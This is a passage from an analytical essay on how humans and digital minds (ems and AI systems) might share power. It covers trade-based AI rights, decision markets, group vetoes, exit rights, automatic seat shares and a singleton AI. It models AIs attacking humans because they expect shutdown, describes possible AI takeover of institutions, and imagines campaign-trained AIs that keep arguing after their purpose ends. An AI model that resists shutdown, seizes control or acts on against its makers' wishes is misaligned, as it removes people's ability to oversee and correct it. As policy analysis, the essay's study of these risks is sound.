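Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening AIs with punishment would not deter them, because they already expect to be shut down. A contract not to fight would not prevent an attack either, because breaking it would leave no working court and perhaps nobody to sue. If humans merely promise not to delete AIs, they lose what the AIs gain, so they have a strong reason to take the promise back.

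Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from it and a court can enforce each small exchange. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The AIs must also be able to keep what they earn and sue anyone who harms them, or their customers could rob them. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and made foreigners reluctant to do business in Portugal.

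The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary. That is true only if the parties are very patient. If each side values the next exchange at $d$ times the present one, then endless trade is worth

$$3 + 3d + 3d^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-d}$$

This exceeds 5,000 only when $d$ is above 0.9994. With $d = 0.99$, even trading forever is worth only 300. If the parties trade once a day, a $d$ above 0.9994 means valuing next year at about 80% or more of this one. A human might do that, but an em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences almost three years between daily trades.

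The solved game also still has two stable outcomes. If one side expects the other to attack, attacking gives it 1,000 and trading gives it nothing. Let $V$ be the value of continued trade, and suppose the other side either attacks at once or never does. Trading is better only if the chance that the other side will trade is at least

$$\frac{1{,}000}{V - 4{,}000}$$

At $V = 5{,}001$, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace, while at $V = 10{,}000$ a one-in-six chance that it will is enough. So trade makes peace possible, but it has to be very valuable to overcome much distrust.

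Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade can promote peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But all these cases involve humans who needed one another's goods, and Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

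The argument therefore depends heavily on whether humans will keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would make nobody safer if humans had nothing to sell. They hope mainly that comparative advantage will prevent this. Suppose an em can design 100 circuits or inspect 10 generators in an hour, while a human can manage one of either. In the time each takes to inspect a generator, the em could design 10 circuits and the human could design one. Both therefore gain if the em gives the human five circuits for each inspection.

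But the em could copy herself and have the copy inspect the generators instead of employing the human. Comparative advantage keeps the human employed if em labour is scarce, but Hanson's wage argument implies that copying would soon end that scarcity and leave humans without a living wage. Humans could still sell land or other property, but only until they run out, as Salib and Goldstein recognise.

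Delaying political rights is also a problem because a legislature that ems cannot vote for may repeal their property rights. California restricted the property rights of Japanese immigrants, who could do business but could not become citizens or vote. The state barred them from buying farmland in 1913 and closed most of the loopholes in 1920. Rival farmers could vote, and the law lasted until California's supreme court struck it down in 1952, even though buyers and tenants had wanted to trade with the immigrants throughout.

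The proposal is still among the most promising first steps, because it gives a human majority a selfish reason to respect ems before most humans agree that ems are conscious. It suits a period when humans and ems need what the other produces and neither side can easily defeat the other.

### Betting on policies

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), Hanson proposes keeping voting but narrowing its role. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would determine which policies would raise it.

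Suppose a council is considering a cap on copying. In one market, traders buy and sell an asset that pays an amount equal to the country's welfare score ten years from now if the council adopts the cap. In a second market, the asset pays the same amount if the council rejects the cap. If the price is 62 in the first market and 58 in the second, traders expect the cap to raise welfare, and it becomes law. The organisers then cancel every trade in the second market.

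An advantage for ems is that copying does not move market prices, since a new copy brings no new money. But copying can still sway the vote on values and distort the measure of welfare. If welfare means total happiness, the markets will favour any policy that creates more tolerably happy copies, and if it means average happiness, they may favour deleting sad people.

Decision markets also have a statistical flaw. Governments tend to declare emergencies when things are going badly, so the price conditional on an emergency will be low even if declaring one helps. The council could decide a few questions by lottery and count only the bets on those questions, but then most bets would be void and traders would have less reason to study each question.

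Ems on subsistence wages would have almost no money to bet in prediction markets. Hanson can answer that a market on matters of fact needs informed traders, who don't have to be representative of the population. That is a fair answer if traders can only predict events, but a company that owns the data centres could also cause them. It could bet that welfare will fall and then stop running half the em population. The markets therefore need courts that can punish such a company, and hardware that no trader controls.

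Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* is less democratic than his proposal. He argues that ems near subsistence would drift back towards the attitudes of farming societies, which accepted more hierarchy than rich countries do now. He expects most ems to live in a few very dense cities and to get from their clans much of the advice and financial support that people now get elsewhere. He also expects fierce competition to encourage organisations to adopt methods such as decision markets. But competition would favour markets that make an organisation more productive, whether or not they make its members better off.

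### Vetoes for groups

The political scientist Arend Lijphart studied countries that stay democratic despite deep religious or linguistic divisions. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he described four devices they use: a coalition government of all the main groups, a veto for each group over matters vital to it, seats and public jobs in proportion to each group's size, and self-government for each group in its own affairs.

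A clan has one veto whether it has 45 members or 45,000, so copying its members does not strengthen its veto, but the clan might split in two and claim a second. If each group blocks a fifth of all bills, independently of the others, 51% of bills pass when three groups have vetoes and about 1% pass when twenty do. The constitution would therefore have to list the groups, which would exclude anyone who belongs to none of them. Bosnia reserves its three-person presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, neither of whom could stand for the presidency. A generic emulation would have the same complaint in a state that gave vetoes only to "humans" and "clans".

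Vetoes also put more pressure on fast minds than on slow ones. A month's deadlock between humans and ems running at 1,000 times human speed would last 83 years for the ems, so human negotiators could gain concessions by waiting.

Lijphart thought power-sharing worked best when no group had a majority and the groups were similar in size. Cyprus met neither condition when it adopted a power-sharing constitution in 1960. Turkish Cypriots were about 18% of the population but had 30% of the seats in parliament, a vice-president with a veto over defence and foreign affairs, and the power to block tax laws, which they used in 1961. In November 1963 President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed abolishing the vetoes. Fighting broke out the next month, and Greek Cypriots have run the republic's government without Turkish Cypriots ever since. A veto protects a minority well only if the majority needs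 its cooperation to govern.

### Leaving for another jurisdiction

Humans and digital minds could live under separate laws instead of governing together, with anyone free to move between communities, which could take an em a few seconds. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a framework of communities that differ as much as their members like, as long as anyone may leave.

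Besides permission to leave, a right of exit for an em would need to require her old host to hand over her complete, unedited file and delete its own copies. Otherwise, a copy of her would stay behind. Another host would also have to accept her, and someone would have to pay for her hardware. The right would be useless if her current host could edit her so that she never wanted to leave.

The freedom to leave restrains human governments because they lose the people who go. More than 2.5 million people, many of them young and skilled, left East Germany between its founding in 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. It would not have needed the wall if it could have restored every departed engineer from an archive. For digital minds, laws against keeping such archives would therefore matter as much as open borders.

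Separate jurisdictions would also have to leave one another alone. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to the resources of outer space could soon dwarf the others. It might wait until it was overwhelmingly stronger and could coerce them with little loss, rather than risk heavy losses in an early war. Shulman's worry that countries without limits on copying would outgrow the rest applies here too.

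### Shares that change automatically

A constitution can keep the groups together and let their shares follow a measured quantity, as American House seats follow the census. For ems, the main question is how fast they should follow. Let $s_t$ be a group's share of the seats in year $t$, $m_t$ its measured share of the population, and $\lambda$ the fraction of the gap that closes each year:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \lambda\,(m_t - s_t)$$

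Suppose ems hold 20% of the seats when their share of the population jumps to 90% and stays there. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they have 27% of the seats after a year and a majority after six. This gives humans time to adapt, but for six years most of the population has a minority of the seats, and the ems may be strong enough to object. With $\lambda = 1$, ems have 90% of the seats within a year, which removes the mismatch but also ends the human majority. A drafter cannot choose the best $\lambda$ without some idea of how quickly strength will change.

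Allocating power by wealth instead of population would remove the reward for making copies but give control to whoever owned the hardware. A law could also require two majorities. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the Union's population. A similar rule might require a majority of voters and a majority of groups, so that neither copying voters nor splitting groups would be enough to pass a law.

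People also change automatic rules when the results hurt. In 2001 Sweden adopted a mechanism that slows the growth of pensions whenever the pension system's debts exceed its assets. When it was about to operate for the first time, after the financial crisis of 2008, parliament changed the calculation to reduce the cut. The rule survived, perhaps because parliament had softened its effect. If a formula were going to transfer control of a country, the people losing control would have a much stronger motive to change it, and they would still hold a majority when they saw the transfer coming.

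### Letting one AI decide

Commitment problems arise because no one can force the parties to keep their agreements. One proposal relies on an AI far stronger than everyone else combined, which could enforce any settlement and adjust it as the population changed. Bostrom calls a world order with a single highest decision-maker a singleton. Under this proposal, humans would not need to design a constitution for ems, because the AI would find a better one.

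One objection is that someone must first decide what the AI should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) tries to avoid choosing those aims directly by having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act where those wishes agreed. But the AI's makers must still decide whose wishes to consult. Consulting every mind running on the launch date would let a clan of ems gain influence by copying itself just before launch, while consulting only humans would exclude ems from the electorate without giving them a say in that decision.

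A launch would also be like an election that could never be repeated, so in the earlier condition for losers to accept defeat, their chance of winning later elections would be zero. With the same illustrative figures, they would fight to prevent the launch if they had more than a 10% chance of succeeding. Agreeing on the aims beforehand, perhaps on something like the 99.99–0.01 split, could give them a reason not to fight. But an error in the aims might be permanent, and Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific, permanent choices early, especially changes that would remove people's wish to reverse them.

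### Human categories for other minds

The blogger Zack Davis objects that Bostrom and Shulman's propositions apply ideas such as rights, consent and exploitation to beings that those ideas may not fit. He argues that the ideas developed among animals that evolved to hate coercion. An AI's makers choose what it wants, so he sees them as more like the environment in which a species evolved than like a king who must be restrained by a Magna Carta.

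Davis imagines a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue for its candidate online. The candidate loses, but the systems keep arguing. Davis thinks the main problem is that the campaign built systems whose deepest wish nobody else wants to grant, not whether they have a right to free speech. Being silenced might be far worse for such a system than for a human, perhaps more like suffocation, because arguing is all its makers selected it to do.

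He also doubts that cooperation will carry over. He suggests that humans repay favours and keep bargains partly because their ancestors lived among people of similar strength, and humanity's treatment of weaker animals is not encouraging. He likes the 99.99–0.01 split and notes that it would suit humans just as well if the other party were an AI that only wanted paperclips, but he sees no way of knowing that both sides had actually made the deal.

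Bostrom replied in the comments that the list was what remained of a book he and Shulman had given up writing. He agreed that reasoning by analogy probably works poorly here, but thought reasoning from first principles might be just as error-prone or worse. He hoped that using both would avoid a fatal mistake.

Davis's criticism is strong for AI systems of new designs but much weaker for ems, who would start with human drives and would presumably resent servitude as the people they came from would. The criticism barely affects hardware inspection, which does not depend on what the minds want. Contract rights depend on minds having goals they can advance by trading, and ordinary punishment depends on minds fearing it. Bostrom and Shulman note that members of a self-sacrificing group may not fear punishment, so the law might have to threaten the group's goals or its creators instead.

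The table compares the proposals under the three distributions of power: a few owners control the hardware, ownership is spread widely among ems, or a few clans dominate.

| Proposal | A few owners | Wide ownership | A few clans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that enforces agreements | Owners have little reason to accept it | Useful if ordinary citizens can trust the inspection | Useful if clans can check one another's designs |
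| Joint control of forces | Owners can refuse to share command | Workable if started early | Workable if each clan has only one key |
| Hardware inspection | Owners may capture the inspectors | Workable but intrusive | Clans may inspect one another and neglect everyone else |
| 99.99–0.01 split | Depends on what the owners want | Needs taxes and an enforcer | Needs clans that will go on paying |
| Designed majority | Owners design it for themselves | Vulnerable to drift and fast copying | Works only if the strongest clans belong to it |
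| Property and contracts first | Helps ems most, but owners can block it | Protects trade that already exists | Fails if clans stop needing human goods |
| Decision markets | Owners can cause the events they bet on | Best conditions | Rich clans may be able to do the same |
| Group vetoes | The off switch overrides them | Hard to say who forms a group | Works if no clan can govern alone |
| Separate jurisdictions | Owners can keep the file | Best conditions | Works until one clan outgrows the rest |
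| Automatic shares | Owners can falsify the count | Workable if shares change gradually | Clans copy themselves to gain seats |
| A single dominant AI | Owners choose its aims | Needs agreement before launch | Clans race to launch first |
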